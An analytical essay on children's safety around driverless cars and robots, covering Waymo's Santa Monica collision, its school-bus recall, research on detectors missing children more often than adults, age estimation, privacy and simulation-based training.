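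Slowing down near a school adds only seconds to a trip. Over 50 metres, driving at 15 miles an hour instead of 17 takes 0.9 seconds longer, and driving at 10 takes 4.6 seconds longer. Suppose that driving at 10 prevents a collision with a child only once in every 100,000 passes. The delay over all those passes would total 460,000 seconds, or a little over five days, but no passenger would notice their share of it. Most people would accept that delay to prevent one child from being hit by a car, even at low speed. The case for slowing down is weaker on ordinary streets, where hidden children are much rarer and impatient drivers behind the car might overtake it.

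### The attentive driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo presents the collision as evidence that its cars are safe. It says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 miles an hour, rather than 6. An impact at 14 miles an hour has over five times the energy of one at 6, so if the estimate is right, the car's quick braking spared her a much worse injury.

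The model is almost certainly NIEON, which Waymo's researchers published in 2022. KQED's article links Waymo's claim to a company post from September of that year. The name stands for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so they are better than many real drivers.

To build the model, the researchers went through recordings of real crashes and near-crashes and identified when the first sign of trouble appeared, when the danger was obvious, and when the driver reacted. Drivers tend to react sooner when the danger becomes obvious quickly, and the researchers fitted a formula to this relationship. For a new case, the formula estimates when an attentive driver would respond, and a second part of the model supplies typical human braking or steering. A simulation then shows whether the modelled driver would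 hit anyone, and at what speed.

Waymo's post gives only the model's result for Santa Monica, but we can work out roughly what an impact at 14 mph implies. If the modelled driver approached at 17 mph and braked as hard as the car did, the driver must have started braking about 0.3 seconds later. That is a believable advantage for a computer over a person. The modelled driver can't have approached much faster than 17 mph, because at more than about 21 mph, even a driver who started braking as early as the car did would have hit the girl at more than 14 mph.

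The comparison seems to put a human driver in the car's position, at about the car's speed, and measure which brakes sooner. It leaves out whether an attentive driver would have been going that fast. Someone who has just stopped outside a school and seen children getting out of cars may well slow down before any child runs out.

Approaching more slowly can easily make up for reacting 0.3 seconds later. A driver who reacted that much later than the Waymo car, but approached at 13 miles an hour instead of 17 with the same brakes, would have hit the girl at about 4 miles an hour, more gently than the car did. At 12 miles an hour, the driver would have stopped before reaching her.

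This omission matters more because the researchers' own theory treats a driver's reaction as a response to surprise, which depends on what the driver expected. A driver who expects children to run out needs less evidence before braking, so an attentive driver outside a school at half past eight might also react sooner than the same driver elsewhere. Peer review of the model doesn't show whether Waymo allowed for this when it applied the model here.

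The comparison leaves out whether the car was appropriately cautious, given that it was close to the school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were present. NHTSA is investigating that question, as well as how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones and on nearby streets.

Waymo could reply that many real drivers are neither attentive nor cautious. If the typical driver on 24th Street drives at 25 miles an hour while glancing at a phone, replacing that driver with a Waymo car would protect children even if the car is less careful than it could be. Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets made a similar argument in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, citing the cars' steady speeds and quick reactions. The Teamsters union, whose members' jobs the cars threaten, called on California to suspend Waymo's permit.

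Both Waymo and its critics could be right, because they are comparing the car with different things. A single collision can't show whether Waymo's cars should replace human drivers, because that depends on how often each hits children. Whether this car should have been going more slowly depends on how long slowing down would have delayed it, which is about a second. The question of speed is more useful to a designer, since a company can reprogram its cars to slow down near schools whatever human drivers do.

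NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. It stopped almost immediately, and a Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Stopping is normally right but isn't always enough. In November 2025, KQED reports, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted it. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 miles an hour and tried to leave before it had stopped. A car that has just hit someone needs to determine where that person is before it moves or stays put, and remote staff can help only if they can see enough through its cameras.

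### School buses

Lawmakers addressed the danger of hidden children long before driverless cars existed. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. A bus can hide a child completely, and children getting off may cross without looking. Drivers therefore have to stop and stay stopped even if they can't see anyone, rather than judge for themselves whether a child is about to appear.

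Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, even though stopping for one should suit a computer well, since it only has to recognise the bus and wait. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

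Each part of the software had a sensible purpose. Keeping clear of buses is normally considerate, and better predictions of other vehicles' intentions ought to make a car safer. The failure occurred because the software let a prediction override a rule meant to make prediction unnecessary. A planner could avoid this by treating the bus's signals as a strict limit, like the safety filters that overrule a robot's planner, instead of weighing them against other considerations.

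Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then kept going. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October after a case in Atlanta. It thought earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo installed new software on all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the old version, which had been on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

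Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district had documented 19 incidents by then and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo in a letter whether it had done so or planned to.

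The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote employee a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

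Waymo had recalled the software to fix a different failure. This time the car stopped correctly, but a remote employee then mistakenly gave it permission to pass the bus illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, but that is a poor excuse for a system that can consult a remote employee and has no reason to hurry. When the software detects a possible school bus, one mistaken answer should not be enough to set the car moving, because waiting unnecessarily loses perhaps a minute and passing a real school bus could kill a child.

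### Incidents after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found the fix inadequate.

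Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential, which makes it hard to interpret NHTSA's statement that most of them came after the update. The update may still have helped, because only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, and about 24 weeks of school remained before the summer. If the update had halved the weekly number of incidents, 60% of them would still have come after it.

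Waymo replies that it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) adds in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and wants further discussion of how recalls should work for driverless software, which a company can keep updating.

If the cars really did stop passing buses in March, the later updates seem to have worked, but the first update, which Waymo described as better than human drivers, probably removed less than half of the problem. The incidents after the first update would all have happened within about 15 weeks of school, from mid-November to the end of March. They outnumbered the incidents from the eight weeks before it, so they must have continued at more than half the earlier weekly rate, unless the cars were meeting many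 more buses by then.

Citations also don't capture every incident. A car gets one only if somebody records the violation and an official acts on it, and schools were closed for part of the period since March. Waymo could settle the matter by using its own logs to calculate the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which its car waited until the bus's signals were off.

Riggs told KQED in January that the reported bus incidents were not all alike and that Waymo's cars were not entirely at fault in every one. The Austin case supports him. He also expected that after a software patch, Waymo's cars "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". That may be true of a specific fault, but several different faults can cause a car to drive past a bus. Correcting how the software predicts a bus's movements, for example, doesn't prevent an employee in Michigan from giving a wrong answer.

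Keeping the cars off the road at school travel times, as the Austin district requested, would have prevented these incidents whatever their cause. A similar restriction in Santa Monica would have kept the Waymo car off 24th Street that morning. However, the passenger it had just dropped off might well have come in a car with a human driver instead, and replacing Waymo's cars with ordinary ones might not make the street any safer. Requiring the cars to pass schools at 10 miles an hour during those times would avoid this problem and add a few seconds to each trip.

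## Do robots detect and predict children as well as adults?

Even a car driving slowly past a school can stop for a child only if its software detects the child. In the largest tests so far, detection software missed children in plain view far more often than adults. The detectors tested are now several years old, and there is little evidence on whether newer ones detect children as well as adults.

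### The 2023 tests

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 24 detectors and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. Most of the detectors relied on visual features that engineers had specified by hand, an approach that deep learning has since replaced. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians, which gave 591 children and 19,524 adults.

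| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5% | 27% |
| Faster RCNN | 5% | 26% |
| YOLOX | 13% | 42% |
| RetinaNet | 14% | 44% |
| MGAN | 34% | 47% |
| ALFNet | 37% | 53% |
| CSP | 38% | 50% |
| PRNet | 45% | 61% |

On average, the detectors missed 24% of adults and 44% of children. The paper reports this difference as "20.14% higher", meaning percentage points; the miss rate for children was 85% higher than for adults. The two most accurate detectors missed the fewest children, but they still missed children about five times as often as adults. The least accurate detector missed children only 1.4 times as often. A company that switches to a much more accurate detector could therefore help adults more than children.

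At night, the average miss rate for children rose from 41% to 63%. The published percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared in night images, so the exact night rate is uncertain, but the miss rate for adults also rose, to double its daytime level.

These miss rates don't translate directly into collision rates. A child counted as detected only if the overlap between the software's box and the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. If the software drew a single box around a mother and the toddler holding her hand, the toddler counted as missed, although a car would still brake for the pair. A camera also takes many images a second, which gives the software more chances to detect a child. But misses tend to persist from one image to the next, because the bad light or odd posture that caused one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. A detector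 with a 26% miss rate would therefore miss a child five times in a row more often than the roughly one time in 800 expected if misses were independent.

But the test was easy. Li and colleagues included only people at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. This mostly excluded children stepping out from behind parked cars, as the girl in Santa Monica did.

### Newer detectors

No published test seems to compare miss rates for children and adults among the conventional detectors released in 2025 and 2026. Recent studies of detectors have either examined other questions or combined their results for children and adults. Researchers have begun to test vision-language models for a difference between the two groups.

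*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians, looking at posture and which parts of the body were hidden. Two of the detectors were versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose model from 2025, without extra training on pedestrians. At a typical setting, they missed about 19% and 20% of people. Cascade R-CNN, an older design that had been trained on pedestrians, missed under 6%. A detector's release date is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds people, so we can't assume that the gap for children has closed just because detectors are newer.

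In *LTV-YOLO*, Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues (2026) present a detector for young and small pedestrians that uses a thermal camera, which works in the dark. On their own test images, it reached an average precision of 91%, compared with 81% to 85% for four other detectors. These results compare the detectors with each other but don't show whether any of them still favours adults.

### Cruise's internal concerns

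Companies have better data than academics, and in 2023 The Intercept obtained internal documents from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), the documents showed that Cruise knew its cars had trouble detecting children and might not drive more carefully near them. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* describes a test drive in which the software recognised a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 miles an hour.

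These are different faults. Software can fail to detect a child, or detect a person but not recognise them as a child. The dummy test points to a later failure, in planning or braking, which a better detector would not have fixed.

Erik Moser, Cruise's director of communications, replied that the company had the lowest tolerance for the risk of hitting children and that its cars had never hit one on the road. He put the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles and said that Cruise had since reduced it, according to Newsio's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* (2023). To be 95% confident from its driving record alone that the true rate was no higher than this, Cruise would have needed to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child. The estimate must have come largely from modelling, so its accuracy depended on the company's assumptions about how children behave and how well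 its cars detected them.

### Why detectors miss children

Several things could cause the gap, and each calls for a different remedy.

A detector may have seen too few children in training. Children were 3% of the people Li and colleagues labelled, and they are probably about as rare in the images that detectors learn from. To test this explanation, engineers could train the same detector separately on equally large sets of images in which 1%, 5% and 20% of the people are children, then compare the results on the same test images. Li and colleagues instead removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images and found that the gap in miss rates between children and adults remained. This doesn't test the explanation, because the detectors' training hadn't changed. The gap was also expected to remain, since a random fifth of the adults should have about the same miss rate as all of them.

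Children also look smaller than adults at the same distance. Li and colleagues showed that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, which fits the idea that detectors miss children because they look small, but doesn't establish it. A better check would compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap in detection disappeared, size would be the cause, and a sharper camera might fix it. A safety assessment should still compare children and adults at the same distance, because a robot has to stop as early for a child as for an adult.

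Children's smaller size matters most when they are far from the vehicle. *Descriptor* (2026), a paper on a collection of thermal street images, calculates that automatic emergency braking requires detecting a one-metre child who is only about 17 or 23 pixels tall, depending on the sensor. Thermal cameras have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so this isn't directly comparable with the 50-pixel limit in the 2023 tests, but it suggests that those tests left out some of the sizes that matter. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues for more attention to people close to the car, since missing someone right in front matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. That is clearly right for a slow delivery robot. A child two metres from its camera is large in the image, so the robot's gap between detecting children and detecting adults could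 be quite different from a car's.

Occlusion probably explains little of the gap between children and adults in the 2023 tests, because those tests excluded people who were largely hidden. It should widen the gap on real streets, where low objects such as bins hide more of a child's body than of an adult's. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head. To separate the effect of occlusion from other causes of the gap, researchers could compare children and adults with the same share of the body hidden, and then compare them behind the same bin.

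The effect of posture is harder to predict. The detectors missed people more often if their legs were together or if they were seen from the side, even among people who were large in the image. A running child should be easier to detect because their legs are apart, but they often cross the road side-on, which should make detection harder. The study had no category for crouching or crawling. Simulation is useful here because engineers can replace an adult figure with a child without changing the pose, place, light or anything else. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that simulation revealed disparities that a limited set of real images could not, although the realism of a simulated child depends on its designers.

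*Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* uses synthetic images to train a second program that judges how visible each person is, considering several factors at once, such as occlusion and contrast. If the detector misses someone who should have been easy to find, the likely reason is a gap in its training data. If many of the people missed this way are children, engineers know to add more children to the data rather than improve the camera.

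Missing age labels hide a detector's poor performance on children, though they don't cause it. If 3% of the people in a test are children, Faster RCNN's miss rates of 5.2% for adults and 26.1% for children combine to 5.9%, which looks fine. The standard test for nuScenes, a large driving dataset, hides the difference in the same way. Annotators labelled 23 kinds of object, including children, but the benchmark described in *nuScenes* (2019) scores only ten. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) points out that the benchmark counts children, adults, police officers and construction workers together as pedestrians.

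When Ma and colleagues scored every kind of object separately, a widely used detector called CenterPoint had an average precision of 0.1 out of 100 for children. It may still have detected them, because this test gives no credit for finding a child but labelling them an adult. Ma and colleagues added a score that gives partial credit, since mistaking a child for an adult is much better than missing the child. Mislabelling a child may not matter for a robot that treats every unidentified person as a possible child.

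### Predicting where a child will go

There is less evidence on predicting movement. Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems*, tested two trajectory predictors, BiTraP and SGNet, on three video datasets, JAAD, PIE and TITAN. Both predictors were less accurate for children and older people than for other adults, and about equally accurate for men and women. An earlier paper, *Discovering and Understanding Algorithmic Biases in Autonomous Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions*, describes the same comparison in nearly the same words, so the two should probably count as one study.

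Sources disagree about whether these videos identify children. Xu and Wang compared age groups in all three collections. But *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts traffic lights for slower pedestrians, states that JAAD and PIE have no labels for children, and uses the BGVP collection instead. The most likely explanation is that the age groups are recorded as notes about individual pedestrians, whereas the traffic-light system needed "child" as a category that a detector could learn. ETH and UCY, two older collections that many prediction papers use, don't record age. Xu and Wang describe children as significantly underrepresented in training data, and children are one of the rare classes in nuScenes.

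A predictor could make larger errors for children because they move less regularly, or because it learned from too few of them. Comparing it with the simplest method, which assumes that people keep a constant speed and direction, can help separate these causes. The simple method learns nothing from data, so if it also does worse on children, their movement must be harder to predict. If the gap between children and adults is even larger for the learned predictor, that would suggest it was also trained on too few children.

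Walking speed and the unit of measurement also affect prediction error. A toddler wandering at half a metre a second can't get far from their predicted position, so the error in metres may be smaller than for a commuter, even if the toddler constantly changes direction. Researchers often measure error in pixels for predictors that use a car's camera, which makes anyone close to the car look less predictable. A fair comparison would use metres and match children and adults by speed.

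ATR's public tracking data from the Osaka mall would allow most of this. The data don't include age, but researchers could use height to compare people under 1.25 metres, who are nearly all young children, with people over 1.5 metres. They should also separate children walking right beside an adult from children on their own. A child holding a parent's hand moves at the parent's pace and may be easy to predict. If most children in the mall were doing that, an average over all children would hide the results for children on their own, who matter most for safety. The data are over a decade old and come from one building, but they cover 92 days and should contain far more children than any collection of labelled street video.

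### How a machine decides that someone is a child

The Osaka escape system classed anyone under 1.38 metres as a child. Japanese children average roughly 1.28 metres at age eight and then grow about six centimetres a year until twelve. If heights at each age have a standard deviation of six centimetres, the system misclassifies these shares:

| Age | Average height | Share classed as adults |
|---|---|---|
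| 8 | 1.28 m | 5% |
| 9 | 1.34 m | 25% |
| 10 | 1.40 m | 63% |
| 11 | 1.46 m | 91% |
| 12 | 1.52 m | 99% |

Shoes that add 2.5 centimetres would raise the share of nine-year-olds above the height threshold to 40%. The threshold suits the children who caused most concern in the mall, since those interviewed after attacking the robot were aged five to nine. But the escape planner, which steers the robot towards adults, would also misclassify a group of eleven-year-olds as adults and steer towards them.

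Some adults are also shorter than the height cutoff. If women over 80 average 1.47 metres with the same spread, about one in 15 of them would count as a child, as would many wheelchair users and anyone bending down to tie a shoe. This mistake is harmless or even helpful if the robot slows down near children, because these people may also need more time and space. But a robot that runs away from groups of children would also run away from groups of these adults, who could find it insulting.

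Ceiling sensors measure height directly. A robot with an ordinary camera has to calculate it from the person's height in the image and their distance. If the robot overestimates the distance by 10%, it will calculate that a 1.30-metre child is 1.43 metres tall and classify them as an adult. Body proportions don't depend on distance. A five-year-old's head is about a sixth of their height, and an adult's is between a seventh and an eighth. But if both people are 50 pixels tall in the image, their heads differ by less than two pixels, and a woolly hat on the adult would cancel that difference.

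Gait is another possible clue, since small children take shorter, quicker steps. Measuring it would mean watching several steps, which takes perhaps two seconds, and a child running at 3 metres a second covers 6 metres in that time. Gait might therefore help with a child who has been walking nearby for a while, but not with one who has just run out or is standing still.

Faces contain more information about age, but software estimates age from them imprecisely. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes an image-based system whose age estimates for children were off by an average of 4.64 years. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, it would judge a ten-year-old to be 14 or older about a quarter of the time. Brightening the images lowered the estimates by 0.8 to 1.8 years, so the same child could seem older or younger as the light changed.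 The paper warns against treating the estimates as evidence of age. It also found that a general-purpose age estimator did slightly better than this system on test sets that included adults, but clearly worse on children up to 12, so a robot's makers shouldn't choose an estimator by its overall score.

Even telling whether a picture contains a child is difficult. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, found that the best of three methods recognised 75.3% of the images containing children. Their 10,000 images include drawings and partly visible bodies, which makes the task harder in some ways than a robot's. A robot can also combine clues over time and use a range sensor, which none of those methods could do. Kyoto University has published laser scans that robots made of people in a shopping centre, with age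 labels added by hand, so researchers can test how well body shape alone indicates age when scanned from a robot's position.

For most robots, I think measuring height with a range sensor is the best first method for telling children from adults. It works in the dark and when the person is facing away, and its mistakes are easy to foresee. A designer who wants the robot to treat twelve-year-olds as children can raise the height threshold to 1.6 metres and accept that the robot will also be more careful around many adults.

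### Privacy and the missing recordings

Closing these gaps requires recordings of children, but there are good reasons to limit such recordings. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, video of an identifiable person is personal data. An organisation can sometimes record people without their consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, but it must weigh that interest against theirs and give particular weight to the interests of children.

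Asking parents for consent is fairer, but it changes which children are in the data. A researcher can ask a father standing beside his daughter, but not the parents of three boys who are out by themselves, and those boys are more likely to chase a robot. If the researcher deletes everyone without consent, the recordings will mostly show supervised children, and a robot trained on them will learn least about the children at greatest risk.

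Blurring faces is a common compromise. Faces and number plates in the thermal street images were blurred to satisfy CNIL, the French data protection authority. Blurring keeps body shape, height and movement, which are enough to train a detector, but it removes the detail a robot would need to estimate age from a face or to tell whether a child has looked at it.

A robot could also keep no images and store only each person's path and height, as in the Osaka data. This is much less intrusive, though a path from a front door to a school every morning still identifies a child. ATR restricts its data to research, so a company training a product would have to collect its own.

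Researchers can study how children move from stored paths alone, but they can't tell which children the software missed, because an undetected child leaves no path. To count the misses, someone has to watch the original video. A company could keep the video from a few randomly chosen hours, have trained staff label it on a secure computer, publish the miss rates for children and adults, and then delete the video. This would still record some children without asking anyone, but far fewer than keeping all the video would.

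## How can training cover behaviour that the records do not contain?

More recordings of children would help a robot detect them and predict how they walk past. They would help much less with a child who blocks or chases the robot, because children do this only when a robot is there and reacts. A year of footage from a fixed camera in a public square could contain no examples of this behaviour.

Part of the shortage is easy to fix. Children under 15 make up 18% of France's population, according to *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, but they are often in school during working hours, when much street filming takes place. Filming near schools at four in the afternoon would capture more of them, but only among ordinary traffic, so the footage would still not show how children play with a robot.

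Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that neither simulation nor driving with a person at the wheel can reproduce the range of reactions the company's cars meet when they drive themselves. Waymo has an interest in this view, since it has over 100 million miles of such driving to learn from, but the point is sound. The makers of a new robot can't record how children react to it until it is already among children, so they have to prepare it with something else first.

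### Giving rare examples more weight

The cheapest method reuses the recordings a company already has. During training, software gives each of a network's answers an error score, often −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It then adjusts the network to reduce the total. A training set with the same proportions as the street images that Li and colleagues labelled has 33 adults for every child, so mistakes about children hardly affect the total. Multiplying each child's score by 33 makes the two groups count equally.

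Weighting adds no new examples of children. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) warns that it can make a network worse on common examples and cause it to overfit the rare ones, which means memorising them instead of learning what they have in common. A wrong label on one child would also do as much damage as wrong labels on 33 adults. The gains can be small, too. In tests on driving images in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025), showing a network rare kinds of object more often raised its precision on them by up to 1% and lowered its precision on common ones by up to 1%.

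Weighting by age could even make predictions of movement worse. If most of the recorded children are holding a parent's hand, counting them 33 times will make the predictor assign a higher probability to children walking beside their parents. Weighting by behaviour would be better, because ten seconds of a girl running away from her father would then count for more than several minutes of her walking next to him.

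### Synthetic pictures and movements

In *Synthetic Child*, Zeng (2026) trained software to recognise how children sit at a desk without collecting any photographs of children. Zeng gave a three-dimensional body model the proportions of a child aged 6 to 12 and put it into ten postures, such as slumping over the desk. A program then varied the joint angles at random within anatomical limits. Because the program placed every joint, each figure came with exact joint positions. An image generator turned each figure into a realistic picture in the same pose. Automatic checks and a brief manual review removed about 100 of the 12,000 pictures.

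On about 300 images of real children, the model trained on synthetic pictures of children reached an average precision of 71.2, compared with 58.7 for a model of the same size trained on pictures of adults. Some of this large gain may come from the setting rather than the children, because the synthetic pictures showed people at desks from the angle of a desk camera, and general photographs of adults mostly don't. Training another model on synthetic pictures of adults at the same desks would separate the two effects.

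If someone applies this method to children in the street, the automatic checks could remove the examples that the robot most needs. The checks rely on another pose-recognition program, which its developers tested on adults, and reject pictures in which that program locates the joints with low confidence. Few pictures of seated children failed, but a picture of a toddler crawling under a bench would be more likely to fail because it looks so unlike an adult.

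The body models have a similar bias. Most methods for estimating body shape were trained on data from adults and work poorly on children, according to *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization* (2025). One common remedy is to blend an adult template with an infant one, but a six-year-old modelled this way may not have the proportions of a real six-year-old.

Children's movements are harder to simulate than their body shapes. In *Adult2Child*, Dong, Paryani and colleagues (2017) tried to turn recordings of adults into children's movements using the physics of falling bodies. If a body is scaled by a factor L, its vertical movements scale by L too, but the time each movement takes scales by √L because gravity stays the same. For a 1.75-metre adult and a 1.22-metre child, L is about 0.70, so a jump that takes the adult one second takes the simulated child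 0.83 seconds.

Viewers watched moving dots that marked the joints of a person running on the spot, jumping or waving, and judged whether the person was a child or an adult. The figures below are averages over 23 viewers, who each saw 18 clips of each kind.

| Source of the movement | Clips judged to show a child |
|---|---|
| Real children | 12.0 of 18 |
| Adults, scaled down | 7.4 of 18 |
| Adults, unchanged | 5.7 of 18 |

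Scaling adult motion closed about a quarter of the gap between adults and children. Dong and colleagues noticed that the scaled figures did jumping jacks as fast as children but with the coordination of adults. Their method also kept adult limb proportions.

For a robot's planner, a more serious fault is that scaling changes how someone moves but not where they decide to go. An adult commuter scaled down to a child's size still walks to the station. A planner trained on thousands of such figures would learn to predict that small people behave like slightly slower adults, and it might be more confident in that prediction than a planner trained without any small figures.

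### Simulated children who react

Unlike a recorded pedestrian, a simulated one can react to the robot. The simulator behind the Osaka escape system modelled how long children stay around a robot, but most simulated pedestrians are much cruder. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the standard pedestrian walks to a set destination and avoids whatever is nearby, without deciding whether it is safe to cross.

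*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) replaces these fixed rules with a simulated pedestrian that learns to cross by trial and error. It has human-like limits on how well it sees, how often it can change its decision and how quickly its body responds. After training, it reproduced ten patterns that researchers had documented in real pedestrians, including when people start to cross and how they adjust while crossing.

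This approach could suit children because a designer can change the limits without recording thousands of children. To simulate a six-year-old, the designer could make the simulated child judge a car's speed less accurately, lose attention more often and take the first step late by a varying amount. No published simulator seems to have set these limits using measurements from children.

The simulated child would also need different goals. An adult pedestrian wants to get across, while a child near a robot may want to see what it does. Suppose a simulated child gains 10 points for making the robot react, half as many each time the robot repeats the same reaction, and loses 1 point for the effort of each block. The rewards are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63, so the child blocks the robot four times and stops when the fifth reward would be less than the effort. If the robot has three different reactions,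 each one starts again at 10, and the child may block it 12 times. These numbers are invented, but a planner trained against such a child could learn that varying the robot's reactions prolongs the blocking, which it could not learn from recordings of passers-by.

Simulating groups of children requires the same care. A designer could use the Osaka escalation study to set how much one child's kick raises the chance that another child will kick, but the correlations in that study may overstate how much children influence one another. If the simulated children copied each other more than real children do, the robot would learn to flee from any two children standing together.

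### Searching for movements that make the planner fail

Even a good simulated child will seldom do the one thing that makes a particular planner fail, but engineers can search for it. In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the simulated pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and learns by trial and error to cause a collision. Its score falls with each unlikely movement, and falls much further if the run ends without a collision, so it tends to find the most probable ways for the car to fail.

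The program's estimate of how probable a movement is depends on whose movements it uses as its standard. The penalty grows with the number of standard deviations between a movement and the average. If adults' accelerations have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared and children's 1.5, the same sudden start of 1.5 counts as three deviations for an adult and one for a child. A search using the adult figure would avoid sprints and mostly report collisions with people who drift slowly into the car's path.

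In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that basic adaptive stress testing often produced collisions no car could avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and kept finding the same few failures. They added a reward for collisions unlike those already found. Separately, they checked each moment of a run against a set of driving rules and counted only collisions in which the car had broken them. One search then found a case in which sensor errors caused the car not to stop at all for someone walking out in front of it.

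Blame is a poor basis for choosing which collisions to study when children are involved. In one of Corso and colleagues' examples, the car braked hard, obeyed the rules at every moment and still hit the pedestrian. A search that discards such runs could also discard a collision like the one in Santa Monica, if the car braked as soon as it detected the girl. It would be more useful to rerun each collision with the car approaching a little more slowly, and keep the collisions that the lower speed prevents.

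A search can also produce an attacker that no real person resembles, and training against one has a drawback. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a zebra crossing at 30 kilometres an hour. They created 100 pedestrians who differed in perception, decision-making and movement, and searched for the timing that brought each one closest to being hit. For eight of them, the car and the pedestrian passed the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart, which the team counted as unsafe.

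They then adjusted the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop, using one of three sets of pedestrians: the risky eight, a random set from the same model, or an exaggerated jaywalker who dashes out, freezes in the road and retreats. They then tested every version of the car on the original 100.

| Pedestrians used to adjust the car | Smallest time gap | Runs with sudden braking | Average delay |
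|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky but realistic | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Exaggerated jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the risky but realistic pedestrians are the best to train on, because training on the jaywalker made the car brake too early. However, the 1.80 seconds overstates how well their method works, because the 100 pedestrians in the test included the eight risky ones, and the adjustment had required a gap of at least 1.5 seconds for each of those eight. A test using only pedestrians who had played no part in the adjustment would have been fairer.

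That conclusion may also be wrong for a street with a school. Dashing out, freezing and running back is exaggerated behaviour for an adult but quite believable for a seven-year-old. The car trained on the jaywalker lost 0.2 seconds more per crossing than the one trained on realistic adults, which is a trivial delay near children. Its extra sudden braking is more concerning, since it can throw passengers forward or cause the car behind to hit it.

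### Generated streets

Since late 2025, several companies have announced simulators that generate a car's sensor data in much the same way that AI video generators make video. Waymo (2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive three-dimensional scenes. The simulator produces camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner). Engineers can change what the car does, move other road users around or describe a scene in words. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, the simulator can show things that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

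Waymo's simulated examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, but no child. An elephant mainly has to look convincing, but a simulated child must also behave like a real one to be useful. Waymo gives no figures on how closely any of its simulated pedestrians match real ones.

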